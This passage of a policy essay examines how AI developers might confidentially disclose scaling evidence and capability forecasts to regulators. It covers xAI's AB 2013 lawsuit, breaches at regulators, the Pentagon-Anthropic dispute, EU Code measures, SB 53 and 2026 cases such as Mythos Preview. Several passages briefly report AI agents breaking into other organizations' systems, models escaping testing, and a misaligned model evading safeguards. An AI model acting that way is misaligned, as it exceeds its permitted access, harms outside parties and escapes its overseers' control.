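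The main current test is a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's view that xAI was unlikely to win its property claim "based on the Complaint as pled", so a more detailed complaint might do better.

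xAI's case looks weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the required summaries without suing, as Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out. But a summary of datasets says little about how to train a model, and companies that published one without trouble might still sue over their scaling curves. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from a group that supports the law, expected a decision before the end of 2026. An article in Lawfare argues that the outcome may depend on how strictly the court examines such laws, and that its answer could affect other AI transparency rules.

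### Break-ins at regulators and at AI companies

Attackers target files that regulators hold. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had used to collect lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of each plant's weak points, and security plans from chemical plants. The intruder got in through Ivanti remote-access equipment and planted software on it. CISA said it had encrypted the data and found no evidence of theft, but it couldn't rule out access and warned the companies that June. The law behind the program had expired in July 2023, so the agency was still storing plans it no longer had the power to demand. An AI regulator should have to delete files it no longer needs.

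Other attackers got more:

- In 2016, hackers took unpublished earnings reports from EDGAR, the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the commission, traders used at least 157 of them and made more than $4 million.
- In late 2020, hackers stole documents on Covid-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said that the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.
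- In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back on sending it information electronically.

The banks' reaction matters for AI because one breach could make developers much less cooperative for years, even if the thief learned little.

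AI companies have also lost secrets. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the theft only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers. xAI has accused a former engineer of taking secrets before a planned move to OpenAI.

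These incidents don't show whether companies or governments are better at keeping secrets safe. US agencies have to report major breaches to Congress, while a private company can often keep quiet about a stolen recipe, so the public record is probably less complete for companies. Companies also hold far more than a regulator would need, including the models themselves.

A second copy adds risk even if the overseer's security is as good as the company's. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 5% chance of losing their recipe in a given year, independently of one another. If an overseer with the same 5% risk keeps all five recipes on one server, each developer's chance of losing its recipe nearly doubles, to 9.75%. The chance that all five lose their recipes in the same year rises from about 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 20. A central store of recipes would be an attractive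 target because one breach could expose all five. A central store of forecasts would be much less attractive, because a thief couldn't train a model with them.

### Details that help attackers

Scaling evidence can contain dangerous information unrelated to training. The transcripts behind a hacking score of 57 out of 100 may contain working attacks, even though the score itself doesn't help anyone break into a computer. A biology evaluation may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Charnock and colleagues add that details about a company's safeguards could help adversaries, or a misaligned model, evade them.

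Information that a government keeps secret can still get out. The US National Security Agency had a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

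An overseer can usually understand a forecast without seeing the details of an attack, so the developer can leave attack transcripts out of the scaling file and let a few specialists check a sample. But the people who can fix a newly found flaw need those details quickly. When OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government in 2026 about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, they restricted access to the findings. Such reports need a separate channel from forecasts, with different readers.

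### The Pentagon and Anthropic

AI companies also have to consider what the government itself might do with the evidence, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave them new reasons to worry. The military had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the relationship broke down.

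The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email why training and testing suggested that Claude wasn't safe for such uses. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions.

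Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

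The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo. The government had warned of hidden access to deployed models but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

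The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously Hegseth's warning that a model with too many constraints could shut down during a military operation.

The courts split partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the San Francisco case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The law in the Washington case refers to "any person", and the majority read its verbs as neutral, so the company's motives didn't matter. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that openly negotiated contract terms can now count as a security risk. Judge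 Karen Henderson, dissenting, said Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. The two courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The Pentagon can choose another supplier for that reason, as Lin accepted. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon may also punish the supplier it rejects.

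On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

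This dispute shows what a government can do to a developer it has fallen out with, though it didn't involve scaling evidence and so isn't an example of an overseer abusing a confidential file. A file of forecasts would give the government more to use against the developer. A forecast that Anthropic's next model would lead in hacking could have strengthened the case for compelling the company to supply it. A candid note about unreliable behavior could have gone into the memo as evidence of risk. In the litigation, the government did cite a leaked memo in which Amodei had criticized the Pentagon to his staff, although the press report about it was dated the day after the designation.

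Still, while Anthropic was suing the government, it briefed officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before making the model available outside the company in April. Other companies might be less willing to share information, particularly to volunteer bad news.

### Summaries without recipes

Leaving training recipes out of the file is the simplest protection against rivals and spies. The developer can give each recipe a label, such as "recipe A", and list every run with its label, size, compute and scores. The overseer can then refit the curves and see whether the large run has the same label as the small ones. But it can't repeat any of the runs, and it has to trust that "recipe A" means the same thing throughout. To make the labels easier to check, the developer could file a hash of each recipe and keep the recipe itself for inspectors to compare with the hash later.

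Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies normalize sensitive numbers, for example by reporting how much their compute has grown instead of the amount. Rivals would learn less, but the overseer could no longer check the compute against the model's size and training text, so normalized numbers are suitable only for the public version of a report.

### Reading rooms at the company

If inspectors read the recipe at the company and take no copy, thieves can't steal it from a government server. METR has already worked with Anthropic in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR for a report on sabotage risk and answered its questions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that he could hardly have found from a summary.

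Inspectors in a reading room depend on the company, though. It can see which files they open, they may not have their own software, and they can't compare two companies' curves side by side. They also can't be sure that the documents match what the company does. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Security-cleared staff examined Huawei's source code at a center in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw. In 2018 the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. To check a company's documents against its practice, AI inspectors would need to watch a small training run from start to finish, or compare the documented recipe with the computing logs of the large run.

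### Fewer readers

Limiting access to the people who need it, as the FDA does, lowers the risk of leaks and helps contain dangerous details. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 100 readers and 5% with 10.

Letting fewer people read the evidence also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. If each official handles only one company, nobody will spot an error that several companies share. At least a small group should see every developer's forecasts and errors, though it wouldn't need the training recipes.

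### Delay

Delaying publication by six or twelve months would protect most of the commercial value in the earlier example, where a secret lost all its value after eight months. An overseer that gets the file immediately would lose nothing. Outside researchers would lose the chance to object before the model exists, but they could still score the forecast afterwards. Delaying the overseer's access, however, would remove the early warning that justifies the duty to disclose. Delaying publication also does little about information that stays dangerous, so someone has to check each file again before release.

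### Combining companies' figures

An overseer could publish a combined figure for the industry and keep each company's number secret. This would also let companies learn from one another without the direct exchanges of information that Ball notes could break antitrust law. The tobacco industry reports cigarette ingredients in a similar way. A 1984 law let companies give the US government a joint list that didn't identify the company or brand. The list they made public in 1994 had 599 additives and didn't show which cigarettes contained them.

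With only a few AI developers, combined figures can hide a dangerous forecast and still let a developer learn how it compares with its rivals. Suppose five developers forecast scores of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 75 on the hacking exercises, and stronger safeguards start at 60. The average is 37, which looks safe even though one forecast is well above 60. The developer that forecast 75 can subtract its own score and work out that the others average 27.5, so it learns that it is far ahead. In the race model discussed earlier, knowing this can change how much risk a company takes. Combined figures can therefore inform the public about a trend, but an overseer that received nothing else couldn't act against the company that needed attention.

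### Limits on what the government may do with the file

None of these measures does much to stop a government from misusing evidence it lawfully receives. To prevent that, the law has to limit what officials can use the evidence for, and preferably give it to a body that doesn't buy AI or run military operations. US aviation has such an arrangement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use those reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

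An AI law could similarly bar the use of scaling evidence in decisions about contracts or supply-chain designations. The ban would need to be explicit, since the appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security. Ball proposes having private bodies, authorized by the state, oversee developers. That would keep the evidence somewhat further from the Pentagon, but developers could choose their overseer, so the plan needs safeguards to stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

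A strict limit may leave the overseer unable to warn the agencies that need to act. If a forecast suggests that the next model will be able to break into power-grid software, the officials who protect the grid should hear about it before the model is finished. The law would need an exception letting the overseer pass on the expected skill and the likely date, but not the company's name or its training methods. With so few developers, officials could often guess the name, so the ban on using the evidence against the company would have to apply to them too.

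## What AI rules already require companies to report

Governments already receive some confidential evidence about AI models, mostly under European and Californian rules. Of these rules, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring developers to disclose scaling evidence. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter, and the EU published it in July 2025.

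Companies that sign the chapter use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Signatories report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. They write a Framework, the company's overall safety policy, and a Model Report on each model they put on the market.

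### Forecasts and scaling laws in the EU Code

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires signatories to forecast dangerous capabilities. Signatories sort their models into risk tiers defined by what a model can do. For each risk with such tiers, a company has to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A company whose best model is in the second tier for hacking might put the chance of a third-tier model at 20% by June 2027 and 60% by the end of that year.

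This comes close to registration, because each update of the Framework includes a date, a version number and a list of changes, so the AI Office can see whether a company keeps changing its estimate. But small experiments predict a crossing date much less precisely than the score of a planned run, as the earlier hacking example showed. A signatory could honestly file a range of dates so wide that almost no result would contradict it. The Code doesn't require a predicted score for a particular run, which the AI Office could check much sooner.

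The Code also lets companies take account of pooled forecasts made with other developers. Pooling is sensible for estimating an industry trend, but it can weaken a warning from the leading company. Suppose five developers expect to reach the next tier in 6, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. If the first developer moves its estimate halfway towards the median of 24, it files 15 months instead of 6, and the AI Office expects it to reach the tier nine months later than the developer originally estimated. Companies could avoid this by filing their own estimate and the pooled one separately.

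Measure 7.3(4) requires the Model Report to describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. The report must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behavior, and what new safeguards the company plans. These descriptions need only be "high-level", so a sentence about better performance on long software tasks might be enough.

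Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether a model materially changes the risks. The first example is "a description of scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities". Other examples are architectures that use compute much more efficiently, techniques that make it easier to spread training over distant computers, and changes that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

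A curve showing that a new kind of reinforcement learning keeps yielding gains would fit the scaling-law example well, but one showing steady progress towards a dangerous threshold by familiar methods might not, because nothing about it is novel. The measure also calls for a description and doesn't mention the underlying runs or failed fits, so a developer that tried ten fits could describe only one.

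Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the whole Model Report. Companies can remove commercial secrets from the version they publish, but they can redact the AI Office's copy only where the national security laws that apply to them require it. If the US government classified a finding about hacking, for example, an American developer might have to redact it.

Several less prominent measures would help an overseer check a forecast:

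- The Model Report has to include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with the methods of elicitation and scoring.
- It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick flattering ones.
- When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin that takes account of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. It can hardly do this without a record of its errors.
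- The company has to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. If managers used a capability forecast to decide whether a training run was safe, that forecast should be among them.

The first two concern the model that the company is releasing. They don't extend to the smaller models in the series behind it.

### How early the AI Office would know

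A hypothetical signatory decides on 1 February 2027 to train its first model above the EU's threshold, using 5×10^26 FLOP. It starts training on 1 March and releases the model on 1 October.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The notice is therefore due by 15 February. It contains an estimate of the training compute and the method used to produce it, but no forecast of what the model will be able to do.

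The company then has four weeks to approve its Framework and another five business days to give the AI Office access. The AI Office therefore has the timeline estimates by 22 March, three weeks into training. An established developer will already have a Framework, which it has to keep up to date, but it might not revisit its estimates for a year unless it has a specific reason for a new assessment.

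The Model Report isn't due until release on 1 October, so the AI Office could receive the scaling laws in it seven months after training began. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the company still has to send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and the Measure 7.5 information. The drafters evidently considered scaling laws important enough to include in the interim report.

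Reports on older models can fill some of the gap. A signatory generally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and each update must include a new description of the company's plans. But the company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report. A company that leaves its current model unchanged while it trains a much stronger successor could therefore stop sending the AI Office its plans during the months when they matter most. A small amendment could remove this exception for the forward-looking parts of the report, so that the AI Office would keep receiving those plans.

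### A voluntary code with legal penalties behind it

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that no company has to sign the Code and that a signatory can withdraw at any time. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies outside the Code still have to obey the AI Act and show by other means that they do. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

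The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which could exceed the value of keeping a training method secret (at most $333 million in the earlier example).

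Commentators disagree about whether the Commission can also take a model off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can restrict access. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't, and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 of the AI Act supports a position between the two. The Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply, though a rich company could choose to pay the fine instead, at least for a while.

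The fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that leaves a scaling law out of its Model Report hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the omission breached a legal duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks. Its case would be simpler if it had asked for the evidence first, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. The power to request evidence is therefore probably more useful to the AI Office than the scaling clause in the Code.

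It started using that power on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes formal requests with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission told MLex that the requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the subjects included security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She didn't mention scaling experiments or forecasts.

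OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This is some evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short of what a regulator wants, even when a company knows the regulator is watching.

The EU has also addressed some practical problems of inspection. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how companies give evaluators access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts and how it protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be the only way it learns about a fit that a company discarded.

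In their continuing discussions on how to apply the Code, the AI Office and the signatories considered "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026. These clauses let a company relax its own policy if a competitor releases something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the AI Office's view that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company with such a clause may need to forecast its rivals' models as well as its own, and only the AI Office is likely to hold all the estimates.

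### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate clause exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Scaling experiments are research, and most of the models they involve never leave the company, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover these experiments.

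The scope of the AI Act's exemption for scientific research depends partly on what counts as use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act treats systems a company uses itself the same as those it sells, and that a general-purpose model is covered once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service internally. On this reading, the exemption is narrow.

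A large unreleased model that hundreds of employees use to write code would then fall under the Act. The small models in a scaling series almost certainly wouldn't, because the company only trains and measures them. A large model that the company is still testing is the hard case, and it came up in 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

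The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing those two companies did, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

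Uuk's argument is strong for an agent that attacks someone else's website, but it doesn't help much with scaling evidence, which doesn't involve a model escaping. The AI Office has a better way to get that evidence once a model is on the market. The Act lets it request any further information it needs to judge whether a company has complied, which could include the experiments behind the company's risk assessment. It would probably have a weaker case for requesting a forecast of the company's next model, even though that is the forecast it most needs early.

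The Act does impose one duty before release. The European Commission requires companies to notify it while they are developing a model with systemic risk. Signatories have also agreed to assess risks throughout development. The exemption therefore matters most for companies that haven't signed and signatories that withdraw.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU Code, it requires regular reports on models that a company uses only internally. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

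Each of these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

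The internal-use summaries are confidential. The office has to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries under California's public records law. SB 53 allows the office and the attorney general to pass reports of safety incidents and reports from employees to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but that permission doesn't mention the summaries. A warning about the next model could therefore stay with a few emergency officials who have no AI laboratory and no power to inspect the model.

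The duty to summarize "any" assessment also doesn't require a company to make one, and a company that makes none has nothing to summarize. This is the incentive problem in the economic models of disclosure. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses the risks of internal use, and then to follow that framework. A developer that promised an assessment and skipped it would break the law. But the company writes the framework, so it can decide how much to promise, and the law doesn't require it to forecast a model it hasn't trained.

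The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If every missed summary counts as one violation, a company that sent none for a year would owe at most $4 million, less than 1% of the €600 million in the European example. SB 53 probably works better through publicity and its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

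New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The two laws differ most in their deadlines and penalties. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. California shortens the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state is setting up an office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, a regulator that has long handled companies' confidential files.

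Incident reports are poor evidence about scaling because they concern models that already exist and arrive after something has gone wrong. They could still prompt questions, because a model that unexpectedly breaks into a server is probably more capable than its developer forecast.

### Washington's abandoned reporting rule

The US federal government came close to requiring notice of large training runs before they started. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the military and critical industries, to require reports from AI developers. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who held the finished models and how the models performed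 in safety tests.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have had to say whether it planned a training run above the threshold in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify, so the total burden would have been small.

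This proposal had a better reporting schedule than any rule now in force in Europe or California. A company planning a training run for March might have had to mention it the previous autumn, while under the Code companies can wait until release to provide scaling information. The proposal didn't specify scaling curves or numerical forecasts, but officials could have asked for them in the follow-up questions.

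President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never made the proposed rule final. When a reporting duty rests on an executive order, a new president can end it this quickly. Developers that had begun to build reporting systems to comply with the order no longer had a legal reason to maintain them.

The current federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors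 by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of those deadlines requires a company to give the government scaling evidence. If the auditors had access to a company's experiment records, they could still check whether a forecast left out unfavorable fits, and the records would not have to leave the company. But companies hire the auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The standards due in January would be a natural place to require that auditors see failed experiments and report serious problems to someone outside the company.

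### What companies have promised and published

Companies were running something like a series of capability tests before any law required it, because their own policies tied testing to growth in compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests with every doubling of "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 policy used a sixfold increase. Between 10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's interval would give five rounds of tests before the final model, enough to show whether a trend is bending. The other two intervals would give two rounds each, which is too few. All three companies have since revised their policies.

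Anthropic's 2024 policy also committed the company to informally forecasting whether further training would raise test results before the next full round of testing. These forecasts are a limited version of what an overseer would want, but the policy didn't require Anthropic to publish them or check their accuracy afterwards.

AI companies have mostly promised to notify governments once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it would notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 policy that it would aim to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Neither policy committed the company to report a prediction that a future model would reach such a threshold.

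The Code gives companies a reason to write down forecasts. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". But signatories can leave commercially sensitive estimates out of the public versions of their Frameworks, so a company may have made estimates even if none appear there.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent assessment, scored 12 companies' public frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

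The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025 gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but a panel of outside experts did the grading. The average score on Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The criteria and the companies assessed changed between the two years, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

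These grades are based on public documents, and a company with a poor public framework might still send the AI Office a thorough Model Report. The grades also cover much more than forecasting. They are better evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily than of how well they comply with confidential duties, and there is almost no public evidence about that compliance.

Outsiders can help enforce a disclosure law when they can read what companies disclose. In one early dispute, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's published framework then required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. As with trial registries, the group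 could check only what was public. It could read the framework and the model's safety report, but not any internal-use summary.

### Existing rules and the four duties

No rule in the table requires a developer to file a numerical forecast for a particular training run before it starts, or to list the scaling fits it rejected. The EU Code comes closest in the content reported, and the abandoned federal rule came closest in the timing of reports.

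| Rule | Registration | Confidential disclosure | Inspection on request | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | Notice of compute, without a capability forecast | Serious incidents | Documents, other information and access to models | Summary of training data |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Partly, through dated estimates of when a model will pass the next risk tier | Full Framework and Model Report, with scaling laws as an example of relevant information | Model architecture, evaluations and key risk decisions | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
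| California's SB 53 (binding) | None | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and safety incidents | No specific duty for scaling evidence | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | None | Safety incidents within 72 hours | No specific duty for scaling evidence | Safety framework |
| Federal proposal of 2024 (never in force) | Quarterly notice of large runs planned within six months | Answers about training, security and safety tests | Follow-up questions | None |
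| White House Accord (voluntary) | No deadline announced | No deadline announced | Outside auditors hired by the companies | No deadline announced |

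## When governments learned of new AI capabilities: cases from 2026

In 2026, governments learned about new AI capabilities mostly from voluntary briefings and public announcements, and sometimes because an AI agent had broken into a computer system. The cases differ in how early the company knew about the capability, whether its measurements had predicted it, and how soon a government found out.

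### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed officials at several US agencies about Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model publicly on 7 April 2026. It released the model only to selected companies through Project Glasswing, a program that offered them up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their software.

Officials already had reason to expect a model that was better at hacking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Officials could not tell from any of this how large the next jump would be.

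Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, on an index that Epoch AI built from about 15 hacking benchmarks. On the earlier trend, a model this good at exploiting software flaws would have arrived around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend.

Outsiders would have struggled to see this gap in April. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, and the difference became clear only after researchers released harder ones. A version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development had also been very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that this version completed a simulated network attack called Cooling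 Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

An overseer that tested only the early version would have concluded that Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI. To learn otherwise, it would have needed Anthropic's prediction of how much the remaining training would improve the model.

Anthropic may have expected the jump even though it was seven months ahead of a public trend. If Anthropic had predicted it from small runs, a duty to file that forecast could have given officials more time to prepare. If the jump surprised Anthropic too, officials would have received a reassuring forecast under the same duty, followed by evidence of a large error.

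The forecast would also have needed to specify which part of hacking it covered. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding new ones. 21 organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level and 262% more in May, but they were probably also spending much more on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

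By July, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), government officials had begun choosing which organizations could use new models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases.

### Cryptography and the NSA

The cryptography case is the closest of these to confidential disclosure of scaling evidence. It developed over a little more than four months:

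- On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.
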